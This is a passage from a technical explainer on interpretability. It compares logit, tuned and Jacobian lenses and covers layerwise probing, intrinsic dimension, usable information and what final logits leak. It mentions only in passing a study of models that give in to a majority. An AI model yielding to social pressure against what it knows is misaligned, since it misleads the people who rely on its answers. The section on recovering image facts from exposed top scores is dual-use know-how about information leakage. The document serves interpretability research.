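| Tuned lens, layer 24 | Quarter turn, then adds $(0, 3)$ | 2 and 3 | "insect", 73% |
| J-lens, layer 24 | Quarter turn | 2 and 0 | "arachnid", 88% |
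| Any of the three, layer 40 | Nothing | 2 and 3 | "insect", 73% |

The logit lens assigns high probability to the wrong concept because it reads layer-24 coordinates as if they were output coordinates. Its reading happens to match the model's output, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model had settled on "insect" by layer 24.

If the later layers make the same addition throughout the tuned lens's training text, the lens learns both the turn and the addition. It then predicts the output perfectly and does not show that "arachnid" was ever ahead. In a real model the addition would depend on the text, and the tuned lens could include it only to the extent that it was predictable from the layer-24 vector.

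The J-lens gives "arachnid" because the derivative of $R\,h + c$ is $R$. The constant drops out, and with it the uncle's influence.

For each word, the logit lens and the J-lens each define a direction, and moving the layer's vector in that direction raises the word's score. In the example, the two directions for "arachnid" are a quarter turn apart, so their cosine is 0. Zahedi and colleagues found nearly the same angle early in Gemma-3-4B-it, where the cosine averaged over 203 words was 0.06 at layer 8. It rose to 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. Some of the early gap may come from the J-lens rather than the model. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens's directions for different words crowd into a small subspace in the early layers, which by itself makes them nearly perpendicular to the logit lens's.

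### What an average of derivatives leaves out

The J-lens works well in the example partly because the later layers turn every vector the same way. If they instead turned vectors 90 degrees clockwise in half of all texts and 90 degrees anticlockwise in the other half, the two turns would average to the zero matrix. Both words would then score 0 for every vector, even though the later layers preserved the information in each text.

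Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, turn this into a general statement. They split the strength with which the lens responds to a direction $v$ into three factors:

$$\|J_l\,v\| = a(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect that a small change along $v$ has on later final vectors. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. $\rho_\tau$ is high when the effect is similar at every distance in tokens, and $\rho_c$ is high when it is similar in every context. In the case of opposite turns, $\rho_c$ is 0. The product can therefore be small even when a direction has a large effect in each text, if that effect differs between texts. The earlier citrus experiment is the favourable case, since its instruction applies in the same way at every token of the copied sentence.

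The J-lens works less well on words with several meanings. Zahedi and colleagues found that it ranked a country first or second at the position of the country's own name from layer 1. But words from their antonym and translation tasks ranked only about 200th at their own positions at layer 4, and words with more senses in a dictionary database tended to rank worse. For "comfortable", the lens gave formatting symbols up to layer 12, and the word did not reach the top five until layer 23. The vectors still contained the information, since copying the whole vector into another prompt usually produced the right answer for the copied word.

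How far ahead the lens looks is another matter on which the formula can mislead. It mentions all later positions, which suggests a reading of what the model might say at any point in the future. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured how strongly each position affects each later one:

$$E_l(t,t') = \left\| \frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(l)}_{t}} \right\|^2$$

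A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total. In some of them, $t'$ was equal to $t$ or just after it, so the effect was on the next token or one soon after. This effect was especially prominent in later layers. The other pairs involved a few special positions that either influenced many later positions or were influenced by many earlier ones.

To see how much each part contributes, they rebuilt the lens for Qwen3-8B with some of the pairs removed. They then counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept was among the top ten words. The ordinary lens averaged 18.7 over six tasks. A lens that kept only the diagonal scored 17.1, and one without the diagonal scored 15.0. Most of what the J-lens finds is available from the effect on the next token alone, so "present and future outputs" should be read as mainly present outputs. But the lens without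 the diagonal also found most of the intermediates, so the longer-range effects carry concepts too. Keeping only the strongest 20% of pairs raised the score to 22.1, which suggests that the full average is quite noisy.

Ostrow and colleagues prefer effects that persist over many tokens, but their average starts one token after the source and so excludes the diagonal. The short horizon therefore conflicts with their preference less than it seems to.

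A real disagreement concerns what the average means. Yan and colleagues show that if the middle vectors followed a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian would be exactly the best linear predictor of the averaged present and future final vectors:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\;\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

where $f(h)$ is that average of final vectors. Departures from this ideal, together with the curvature that no linear map can capture, produce an error that grows with distance from the output. They offer it as the reason why the lens fails in early layers. Ostrow and colleagues reply that transformers' vectors are notoriously non-Gaussian, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and that an average Jacobian need not resemble the Jacobian of any actual text. The objection looks sound as far as the equation goes. It doesn't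 touch the measurements of how the effect spreads over positions, which need no assumption about the distribution.

When the J-lens shows nothing in an early layer, the cause may be the lens itself. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a variant that picks up some concepts the J-lens never shows, especially ones that occur only in early layers. The J++-lens, which Petrowitsch and colleagues use, averages the Jacobians separately over eight clusters of similar vectors and then combines the averages. The weights for combining them come from tasks with known intermediate answers, so the J++-lens is less independent of a training target than the J-lens.

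All three lenses are also limited to single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to notice that they belong together. A name that takes several tokens, such as "Colosseum" in Llama, may have no vocabulary entry for a lens to return. A list of words doesn't show how they relate, so it doesn't express a proposition, which belief requires.

### The last layer

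At layer 40, the last layer, every lens shows the next-token prediction by construction, because there are no later layers to skip. The logit lens is the model's own output step here, and the tuned lens is trained to match the model's output. For the J-lens, changing a final vector affects only that vector, so the average Jacobian is the identity matrix, up to a scale that the rescaling step removes.

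Some researchers deal with this by leaving out the last layer. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which uses lenses to study models that give in to a majority, excludes it from every range of layers because both the logit lens and the J-lens give the model's output there. Dropping one layer doesn't remove the problem, because the lenses converge over several. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, all three agreed almost completely on the top word in the last few layers. If all three show "arachnid" fading towards layer 40, that counts as only one observation, which anyone could have made by reading the output.

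A concept's disappearance from a lens therefore does not show that it has left the vector. In the worked example, "arachnid" has a J-lens score of 2 at both layer 24 and layer 40, but it drops to second place because the score for "insect" rises by 3. Anyone who knew $R$ and $c$ could recover the layer-24 vector exactly from the final vector $(2, 3)$ by subtracting the addition and undoing the turn. With a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, a concept could fall out of the visible part of the ranking even if its score had not changed. Plotting the word's score as well as its rank guards against mistaking such a drop for the loss of the concept.

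Real vectors can also hold content that barely affects any word's score. Anthropic's team tried to rebuild middle-layer vectors from the J-lens directions of up to about 25 words at a time, and the directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. Even at the depths where the lens works best, then, most of what a vector holds is outside such a word list. A concept could leave the part that the lens turns into words and still be available to a reader trained on that layer.

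### English in the middle of a translation

Even a strong and repeatable lens reading can be open to more than one interpretation. In February 2024, *Do Llamas Work in English?*, by Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, asked whether Meta's Llama-2 models, whose training text was about 90% English, work in English internally when the prompt contains none. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur" for the model to translate as "花". The researchers chose Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English equivalents, and used the logit lens to track the probability of each. They avoided the tuned lens because its training would have turned an English middle state into the Chinese answer, hiding the effect.

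In the first half of the layers, neither word had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word "flower" rose sharply. It then fell while the probability of the Chinese word rose slowly, overtook it and climbed steeply over the last five layers. The pattern was the same in all three model sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and in a task where the model filled in a missing word.

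The obvious interpretation is that Llama-2 translates French into English and then English into Chinese. Alternatively, the middle layers may hold a concept that isn't specific to any language but lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one, because so much of the training data was English. A lens ranks words by score, so it would put "flower" first in either case.

Wendler and colleagues favour the concept interpretation, partly because of a measurement they call token energy. It compares how closely a vector $h$ lines up with the vocabulary's directions $u_w$ to how closely those directions line up with one another:

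$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{w}\cos^2(h, u_w)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{w,w'}\cos^2(u_w, u_{w'})}$$

where $v$ is the size of the vocabulary. In the 70-billion-parameter model, token energy stayed around 20% up to layer 70 of 80 and then rose to 30%, just as Chinese took over. During the English phase, then, most of the vector had little to do with choosing any word. That fits a rich concept better than a bare English word. It doesn't exclude translation through English, though, since a vector could contain the word "flower" along with a great deal else.

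Later evidence complicates the concept interpretation. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) used the logit lens to track the combined probability of English function words (grammatical words such as "the" and "of") during translation into Norwegian Nynorsk. It rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. A concept that leans towards English should favour "flower", but it is hard to see why it should favour "the". The paper concludes that the middle layers default to English and the Latin script, and its patching experiments indicate that this default begins at the same depth. However, the source text was in English, so some of the English in the middle layers may have come from the prompt.

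The default also varies with training. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found that Qwen-3 shifts to English tokens at an earlier layer than two models adapted for Japanese, though it treats its logit-lens readings as suggestive rather than causal evidence. Researchers remain divided. Another possibility, raised in the title of *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026), is that the English comes from the probing method.

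The J-lens also shows English words. When a Chinese prompt asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the opposite of "小" (small), "big" and "bigger" appeared in the middle layers alongside the Chinese answer. Swapping their directions for those of "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to match, so the model was using those directions, but this is what we would expect under both interpretations. The J-lens can also produce English for a reason that doesn't apply to the logit lens, because it averages a vector's effects over a collection of texts. If most of those texts are in English, a language-neutral concept of bigness will mostly have led to the word "big", so the lens will show "big". A J-lens fitted on Chinese text might well show "大" for the same vector.

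## What it means when a property becomes harder to decode in late layers

Researchers can't tell from a lens whether "arachnid" has left the vector. A probe gives better evidence, because they can train a new one at every layer and plot its accuracy against depth. In language models, accuracy often rises and then dips before the last layer. The dip looks the same whether the later layers destroyed the information, recoded it, or added so much other content that the probe can no longer pick it out.

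### How common the late decline is

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) tests how well vectors represent whole texts by using them to classify texts, group them or rank them by relevance. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) ran 32 of its tasks on every layer of several models, including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which is not a transformer. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

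These figures slightly overstate the advantage of the middle layers. A model has dozens of layers, and picking the best one after seeing the test scores produces an apparent gain even if all the layers are equally good. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) call this an oracle gain and compare it with the gain from a simple rule, which is to probe every language model at 60% of its depth, using the rescaled vector that enters the feed-forward network. The rule beat the last layer's residual stream in most evaluations and on average recovered 86% of the gain available from the best location. They chose the rule after seeing results, but using one location for all models and tasks leaves much less room for luck.

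Findings about the middle layers themselves are less consistent. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, ran MTEB tasks on Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to produce embeddings. On most kinds of task, scores rose at first, fell or levelled off at 40–60% of the depth, and then recovered. The best scores came from the last few layers, though not always from the very last. A harder test used triplets of an original sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shared most of the original's words but meant something else. A layer passed if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. When the researchers averaged the vectors over all tokens, the pass rate often fell in the middle layers too.

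The two MTEB studies used different models and different mixes of tasks, so it's hard to say which difference matters. Both found that the last layer is rarely the best. Some decline just before the output is therefore normal for broad properties of a text, so a decline for a particular property is weak evidence that the model processes that property specially.

### The shape of the vectors

Other researchers have looked for the same change without choosing a property to probe. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to say where a vector lies among its neighbours. Points on a crumpled sheet of paper have three coordinates each but an intrinsic dimension of two. The estimate compares each vector's distance to its $2k$-th nearest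 neighbour with its distance to its $k$-th. In $d$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ grows like $r^d$, so

$$\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k} \approx 2^{1/d}$$

A typical ratio of 1.41 suggests two dimensions, and a typical ratio of 1.07 suggests ten. The full method fits the number of dimensions, $d$, to the distribution of these ratios.

The researchers estimated the intrinsic dimension of last-token vectors from 20-token passages, using five models with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. The dimension was only in the tens, and it peaked between about layer 6 and layer 20 in four of the models and between layers 17 and 23 in OPT-6.7B. A second, usually smaller peak followed near the end. When the researchers shuffled the words, the dimension stayed low at every layer, and in Pythia the first peak grew over training, so this peak reflects something the models learned about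 language. It also roughly marks the depth where probes for grammar and meaning start to do fairly well.

Other measures of dimension give the opposite result for the same kind of model. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) counted how many perpendicular directions account for half the variance of the vectors. In Pythia-6.9B the count was 391 in the first layer, 1 in the middle and 96 in the last. Skean and colleagues used an entropy of the form $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of the variance along the $i$-th direction, and also found a dip in Pythia's middle layers. By these measures the vectors are most compressed in the middle layers, while nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension are highest there. This is likely because a few huge entries can dominate the variance, while the distances between near neighbours depend more on the other entries. A claim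 that a model "compresses" at some layer therefore means little without a stated measure.

The geometric study that bears most directly on late layers is by Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*. They trained maps like those of the tuned lens for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, then tracked which directions of the vector each map relied on. The similarity between neighbouring layers rose, levelled off and fell, which gave three phases:

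- In the first 20% of the layers, on average, the model sets up several candidates for the next token, and the vectors spread into more directions.
- Over the next 59%, updates narrow down the candidates without any further spread.
- In the last 21%, large updates in a few directions write the winning token in a form that the unembedding can read.

Larger models had a longer second phase, while the last one kept nearly the same number of layers.

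In all three phases, each layer's update was nearly perpendicular to the vector already in the residual stream. An update that cancelled much of the existing content would point against that vector, so the late layers seem mostly to add content rather than remove it. But an update could delete one small component and still be nearly perpendicular. The phases also come from maps trained to predict the next token, so they provide little evidence about content that doesn't affect the prediction.

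### Properties that fade, return or never decline

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019), Voita and colleagues connected such changes with the training objective. They trained three models with the same architecture on the same data, one to predict the next word, one to fill in masked or replaced words, and one to translate. They sorted the vectors of the 1,000 most frequent tokens into clusters and estimated how much a vector's cluster revealed about the token at its position.

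In the next-word model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer while information about the following word grew. The translation model lost much less information about the current token. In the fill-in model, this information fell at first and then rose in the top two layers, where the model has to output that token. So information about a property can fall and then rise again, and a model's training task influences which properties follow this pattern.

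In modern models, one property can become harder to decode with depth while a closely related one does not. Li and Subramani probed 25 models for a word's lemma (the "walk" in "walked") and for its inflection (the past tense). Linear probes identified the lemma with 80–100% accuracy in the first layers and became less accurate with depth. Accuracy fell from 90% to 30% in DeBERTa-v3-Large but stayed fairly high in Pythia-6.9B. For inflection in English, accuracy was between 90% and 100% at every layer. The factuality signal that Lampinen and colleagues probed was also fairly constant through the final layer.

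Most vision models show no late decline on ordinary photographs. Skean and colleagues found that accuracy on the ImageNet collection kept rising towards the last layers in ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE. Only AIM, which learns by predicting the next patch of an image, peaked in the middle. They conclude that left-to-right prediction causes the mid-depth peak. This fits the vision models but doesn't explain BERT, whose intermediate layers also beat its last one on the text tasks even though it does not predict from left to right. The best layer also depends on the images. Odonnat and colleagues found that intermediate layers did better than the last one on Quickdraw, a set of simple drawings, even in DINOv3. When they corrupted photographs more severely, the best layer moved earlier.

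### Destroyed, recoded or outweighed

A small example separates the three explanations. Let $s$ be $+1$ if the text is about an arachnid and $-1$ if it is about an insect, with both equally likely. Let $z$ stand for everything else in the text that affects the same part of the vector, and suppose that it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At layer 24 the vector's first entry is $s + 0.5z$, and a simple reader takes its sign as the answer. The reader is right whenever the other content fails to flip the sign, which has probability

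$$\Phi\left(\frac{1}{0.5}\right) = \Phi(2) \approx 98\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. By layer 40, later layers have added more of $z$, and the entry is $s + 2z$. The same reader now scores $\Phi(1/2) \approx 69\%$, although the signal is exactly as large as before.

Suppose the vector's second entry holds only $z$. Subtracting twice the second entry from the first then always recovers $s$. The next table compares this case with others. The middle accuracy column is for logistic regression, a standard linear probe, trained from scratch on plenty of layer-40 vectors. In the third row, $a$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on an unrelated feature of the text.

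| What happened to $s$ | Vector at layer 40 | Reader kept from layer 24 | New linear probe | Reader that can also multiply entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outweighed | $(s + 2z,\; z)$ | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| Recoded by a turn | $(z,\; s)$ | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Recoded by multiplication | $(a,\; a s)$ | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Destroyed | $(2z,\; z)$ | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Retraining the probe at each layer corrects for a turn and for any outweighing content that it can estimate from the rest of the vector. If the curve still falls, the cause may be destruction, a nonlinear recoding, or other content that the probe can't remove. A probe with few training examples may also miss a subtraction that exists. When both classes have the same normal spread, the best linear reader's accuracy is

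$$\Phi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\Delta^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \Delta}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two class averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the vectors within a class. Reporting $\Delta$ and $\Sigma$ separately is a cheap way to find out whether a signal shrank or the rest grew.

Some evaluation methods can't learn to ignore irrelevant directions in a vector. As Rizwan and colleagues explain, part of MTEB ranks texts directly by the similarity of their vectors, with no training. Similarity counts every direction, so a large amount of next-token content in the late layers would lower the score even if the meaning were intact. This probably inflates the middle layers' advantage on such tasks. It can't explain the whole advantage, since Odonnat and colleagues still found one when they trained a linear probe at every location.

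The evidence for nonlinear recoding is weaker. Li and Subramani report that small neural networks lose less accuracy on lemmas than linear probes do, and conclude that this information becomes increasingly nonlinear with depth. But in their comparison across languages, linear probes beat the networks on lemmas by 20 to 50 percentage points in every family of models. The gap narrowed in later layers, which is consistent with recoding. Still, the networks never overtook the linear probes, so they didn't find any lemma information that the linear probes missed.

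A signal can also affect the prediction even when other content outweighs it. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) changed the final vectors of ten models along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These changes moved the vocabulary scores less than random changes of the same length did, but on average they altered the predicted probabilities several times as much.

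This is because most words in the vocabulary have almost no chance of coming next, so even large changes to their scores barely affect the prediction. After "She poured the milk into the", the prediction depends mainly on the difference between the scores for "cup" and "glass". If the two are equally likely, raising one score slightly and lowering the other by the same amount changes the prediction, but the same change to two implausible words has almost no effect. Xu found that the least amplified directions carry a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates. "Arachnid" and "insect" are such a pair, so a faint trace of the spider's class in the last vector could still affect which word the model predicts.

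### Why "the information is there" is too weak

The word "destroyed" suggests a quantity that drains away, and information theory has a precise version of it. Let $X$ be the text, $Z$ a property of it, and $H^{(l)}$ the vectors at all positions after layer $l$. Each layer computes its vectors from those of the layer before, so the mutual information can only stay the same or fall:

$$I(Z; X) \;\ge\; I(Z; H^{(1)}) \;\ge\; I(Z; H^{(2)}) \;\ge\; \dots \;\ge\; I(Z; H^{(L)})$$

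This is the data-processing inequality. It clashes with the usual probing curve straight away, because probes often get better over the first layers, where information can't increase. Probe accuracy must therefore track something else, namely how easy the property is to read. (A single position can gain information, since attention brings it in from other positions. That is how the fill-in model could rebuild a token that it had partly lost.)

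*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* makes the clash sharper with a proof that two different texts almost surely give different vectors at the last token of the last layer. Take texts $s$ and $s'$ and consider the squared distance between their final vectors $r$ as a function of the model's weights $\theta$:

$$g(\theta) = \| r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \|^2$$

With smooth activation functions such as GELU, every operation in a transformer is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around each point. The difference between two texts' representations is therefore an analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two texts, for example with an attention head that copies the first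 token at which they differ. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both texts the same representation. Training preserves this, because a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of weights but can't flatten it into a set with no volume.

If no two texts share a final vector, then that vector determines the text, and every $\ge$ in the chain above becomes an equality. By this measure, no property ever fades. Billions of comparisons in six models found no collisions, which is consistent with the proof.

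However, the proof assumes exact arithmetic, while real models often store each number in 16 bits. A vector of 4,096 such numbers has at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible texts of 3,900 tokens than that, so some of them must share a final vector. Even when the text is recoverable in principle, the paper gives no efficient method for recovering it from the final vector alone. Its algorithm needs the vectors at every position of a layer, and works through the text from the start, trying vocabulary entries at each position until one reproduces the observed vector.

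The last row of the table can't occur in a real model exactly as shown, because a strong enough decoder could always recover the text and classify the spider again. But the model can stop representing the finished classification in a form that its own later layers or a simple probe could read.

Geometric measures can lead to the same confusion. Cheng and colleagues tested how well a text's nearest neighbours at one layer predict its nearest neighbours at another. Around the peak in intrinsic dimension, a layer's neighbours predicted those in the first layer poorly, and Cheng and colleagues concluded that the peak layers no longer contain the information from the initial representation. But the measurement shows only that the texts have new neighbours, and another decoding method might still recover the old arrangement.

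### Naming the reader

A usable claim about a late decline has to say who is reading, for example that logistic regression trained on 10,000 sentences identifies the spider's class with 98% accuracy at layer 24 and 69% at layer 40. It should also show how much of the accuracy is the reader's own work. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks for this purpose in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own abilities as well as on the materials. Their random labels are fixed for each word, so that "spider" might always count as a verb, and their measure is selectivity:

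$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than neural-network probes with similar accuracy. Li and Subramani found a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection in most languages, but close to zero for lemmas. Their lemma curves may therefore mostly show how well a probe can memorise which vector goes with which word.

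Control tasks can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method scored 74.48% on the random labels, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, even though other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a representation can't contain information about random labels. A vector that preserves the identity of the word does contain it, because each label is assigned to a word. If late layers preserve the current word less well, accuracy on the control task will fall too. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the property minus accuracy on the control task, could then rise while the property becomes harder to decode, so it is safer to plot both accuracies than only the difference.

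Usable information builds the reader into the definition. For a family of readers $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes, it is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(Z \mid h)\big]$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$ is the lowest loss that a reader in the family can reach without seeing the vector. Harding used the same kind of difference as a lower bound on Shannon information, whereas here it is the quantity of interest. An encrypted letter has all the Shannon information of the original and almost no usable information for a reader without the key. Decrypting it creates usable information, and *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) notes that usable information violates the data-processing inequality for this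 reason. It can rise and fall over the layers, as probing curves do. *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* (2024) adds that a model also brings in knowledge from its weights. The word "spider" doesn't spell out that spiders are arachnids, so a layer that supplies the class makes it usable by readers that don't know any zoology.

In the worked example, a reader limited to the first entry has about 0.91 bits of usable information at layer 24 and 0.16 bits at layer 40, out of a possible 1 bit. The loss looks more serious in bits than in accuracy because accuracy doesn't measure how confident the reader can be. *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (2024) uses usable information instead of accuracy for a similar reason. Layers of LLaMA 2 Chat 13B differed visibly in how well they separated factual from counterfactual evidence, but their test accuracy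 was nearly the same.

The choice of baseline can change where a decline appears. Hewitt and colleagues, in *Conditional probing* (2021), measured what a layer adds beyond the model's input layer. In ELMo and RoBERTa, ordinary probes for part of speech gradually got worse with depth. Most words reveal much of their part of speech by themselves, and this information faded while the information that depended on context stayed readable much deeper into the network. Measuring against the input layer did not change the trend for the other properties they tested.

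A score can also fall because the texts changed. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, rescales a probe's score $R^2$ so that 0 stands for what simple features of the input already predict (the floor) and 1 for the most that the whole input allows (the ceiling):

$$U = \frac{R^2 - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies. On a new kind of data, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less information about the target. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while $U$ rose from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower score didn't indicate a worse representation. The floor and ceiling are constant across layers that process the same texts, so correcting for them can't explain a decline over depth. The correction matters when comparing curves from different prompts or from different positions in a conversation.

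### What the final scores still reveal

The model's last step, the unembedding, loses very little information. It maps a few thousand numbers to scores for a much larger vocabulary, and as long as its columns are linearly independent, anyone with all the scores can solve for the rescaled final vector. Most of the loss comes afterwards, when the model picks one word and an observer sees only that word or a few of the top scores.

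*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information survives at each stage in three models that process both images and text: Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B. The models gave one-word answers to questions like "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" The images were either computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects or ordinary photographs. Blurring the images or adding noise tended to flip answers from "yes" to "no".

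They then trained linear probes to predict facts about the image from three kinds of data at the first word of the answer. One was the residual stream, at whichever layer worked best. Another was the tuned lens's scores for two words, in practice "yes" and "no", traced through all $L$ layers (33 to 41, depending on the model). The third was the model's final scores, or logits, for varying numbers of top words. The two words traced through $L$ layers give $2L$ numbers, so the fair comparison is with the top $2L$ final scores. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

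| Fact about the image | Baseline | Best layer | Lens, two words | Top 2 scores | Top $2L$ scores | Largest set of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object in the question | 12% | 85% | 62% | 14% | 85% | 85% |
| Its shape | 33% | 100% | 93% | 37% | 98% | 100% |
| Its material | 50% | 84% | 69% | 50% | 71% | 82% |
| Its size | 50% | 89% | 81% | 56% | 81% | 87% |
| Number of other objects (average error) | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.13 | 1.78 | 1.27 | 0.84 |
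| Whether a photograph shows a person, when the question is about something else | 50% | 94% | 75% | 50% | 73% | 92% |

The largest set has $15L$ scores for the generated scenes and $13L$ for the photographs, or roughly 430 to 615 words.

Probes can recover almost nothing about colour or shape from the top two scores. Fedzechkina and colleagues say that probes can recover the facts that altered the answer, such as the noise level, from these scores with high accuracy, but their results for the generated scenes are weaker. The error for the noise level was 0.77–0.78, against a baseline of 1.00, and the probes identified the type of noise in 37–51% of cases, against 33% by chance.

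Given more scores, the probes recovered much of the scene. Some of this is unsurprising, since a question about a blue sphere already mentions the colour. But they also recovered properties that the question left out, such as the sphere's size, though less accurately than the ones it mentioned.

The scores contained less information about objects that the question never mentioned. Qwen's top $2L$ scores predicted whether a person was in the photograph with 73% accuracy, and LLaVA's with 84%. Predictions of the number of other objects were also much better than the baseline. But for two of the four properties of background objects, Qwen's scores stayed at chance even with the largest set, while the best layer reached only 65–67%. With the same number of values, the final scores contained about as much information as the lens's readings from all the layers. The lens's readings were still more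 accurate for some background properties, particularly when the researchers decoded them with a small neural network, which detected the person in 90% of cases.

Commercial services often expose only the top 20 scores for each answer. Under that limit, the probes still identified the colour of Qwen's target object in up to 48% of cases, against 12% by chance, but detection of the unmentioned person fell to 52–58%. In two of the tasks, probes did better than chance after training on as few as 100 queries and improved little beyond about 5,000.

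The study also compared how well the image's properties could be decoded at different layers. Probes on the residual stream consistently did best at an intermediate layer, but typically did about as well at the last one. With the tuned lens, scores from intermediate layers almost always predicted the properties worse than the final scores did. Both methods read the same vectors, so whether the information peaked in the middle or at the end depended on the method.

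These probes show what someone could learn from the scores, not what the model used. A sphere's material shouldn't affect whether the model says a sphere is there, and it did not change the probability of "yes", but it could still be decoded from the final scores. A property that can still be decoded at the output may therefore have no effect on the answer.

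## What next-token prediction requires the last layer to keep

Unlike the sphere's material, some properties fade before they reach the final scores. This is partly because a transformer's last-layer vector has far fewer uses than the vectors in earlier layers.

### Who reads the last vector

Layer 40, the last layer of the spider model, computes its keys and values from the vector after layer 39, so only the unembedding uses the vector after layer 40. If two texts produce different vectors there but the same score for every word, the difference can't affect anything else. When the model generates text, each word it selects becomes input, but the selection depends on the last vector only through the scores.

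Training has the same asymmetry. Monea and colleagues split the gradient, which tells training how to adjust the model, by the prediction it comes from. If $\ell_j$ is the loss on the prediction made at position $j$, the gradient for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial h_i^{(l)}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\left[\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial h_i^{(l)}} + \sum_{j=i+1}^{T-1} \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial h_i^{(l)}}\right]$$

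The first term improves the prediction of the next token, and the sum improves all later predictions. At the last layer, $l = L$, the sum is zero. If knowing the spider's class would help predict a word ten tokens later, training can strengthen that information for this purpose at layer 24, but not at layer 40.

Having no reason to keep something is different from having a reason to remove it. Whatever layer 24 wrote stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. Leftover content is rarely invisible to the unembedding either, because the full set of scores usually determines the rescaled final vector. Let $\delta$ be a small leftover in that vector and $u_w$ the unembedding's direction for word $w$. If the prediction $p$ was right without the leftover, the expected loss rises by about

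$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_\delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{w \sim p}(u_w \cdot \delta)$$

The variance weights each word by its probability, so training does little to remove leftover information that changes only the scores of very unlikely words. This would explain why Fedzechkina and colleagues' probes needed many scores, not just the top two, to recover facts irrelevant to the answer.

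An ordinary transformer loses some useful information near the top. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, trained a 12-layer model on educational web pages and probed each position for the token before it. The probe's loss was 2.16 nats at layer 10 and 3.98 at layer 12 (lower is better, and a nat is about 1.44 bits). Later positions need this information about the previous token to find and continue repeated phrases. When Kim switched off the three attention heads that attend most to the previous token, the loss on tokens that could be copied from earlier text rose by 0.300 nats, compared with 0.018 for control heads. In a related design with separate streams for storing context and predicting, removing the storage stream's top layer did not hurt prediction, because no other part of the model uses that layer's output.

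### Two texts that agree on the next token

*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that produces only two texts, "ACA" and "BCB", with equal probability. The second letter is always C, and the third repeats the first. The best possible predictor therefore has a loss of one bit on the first letter and zero on the other two.

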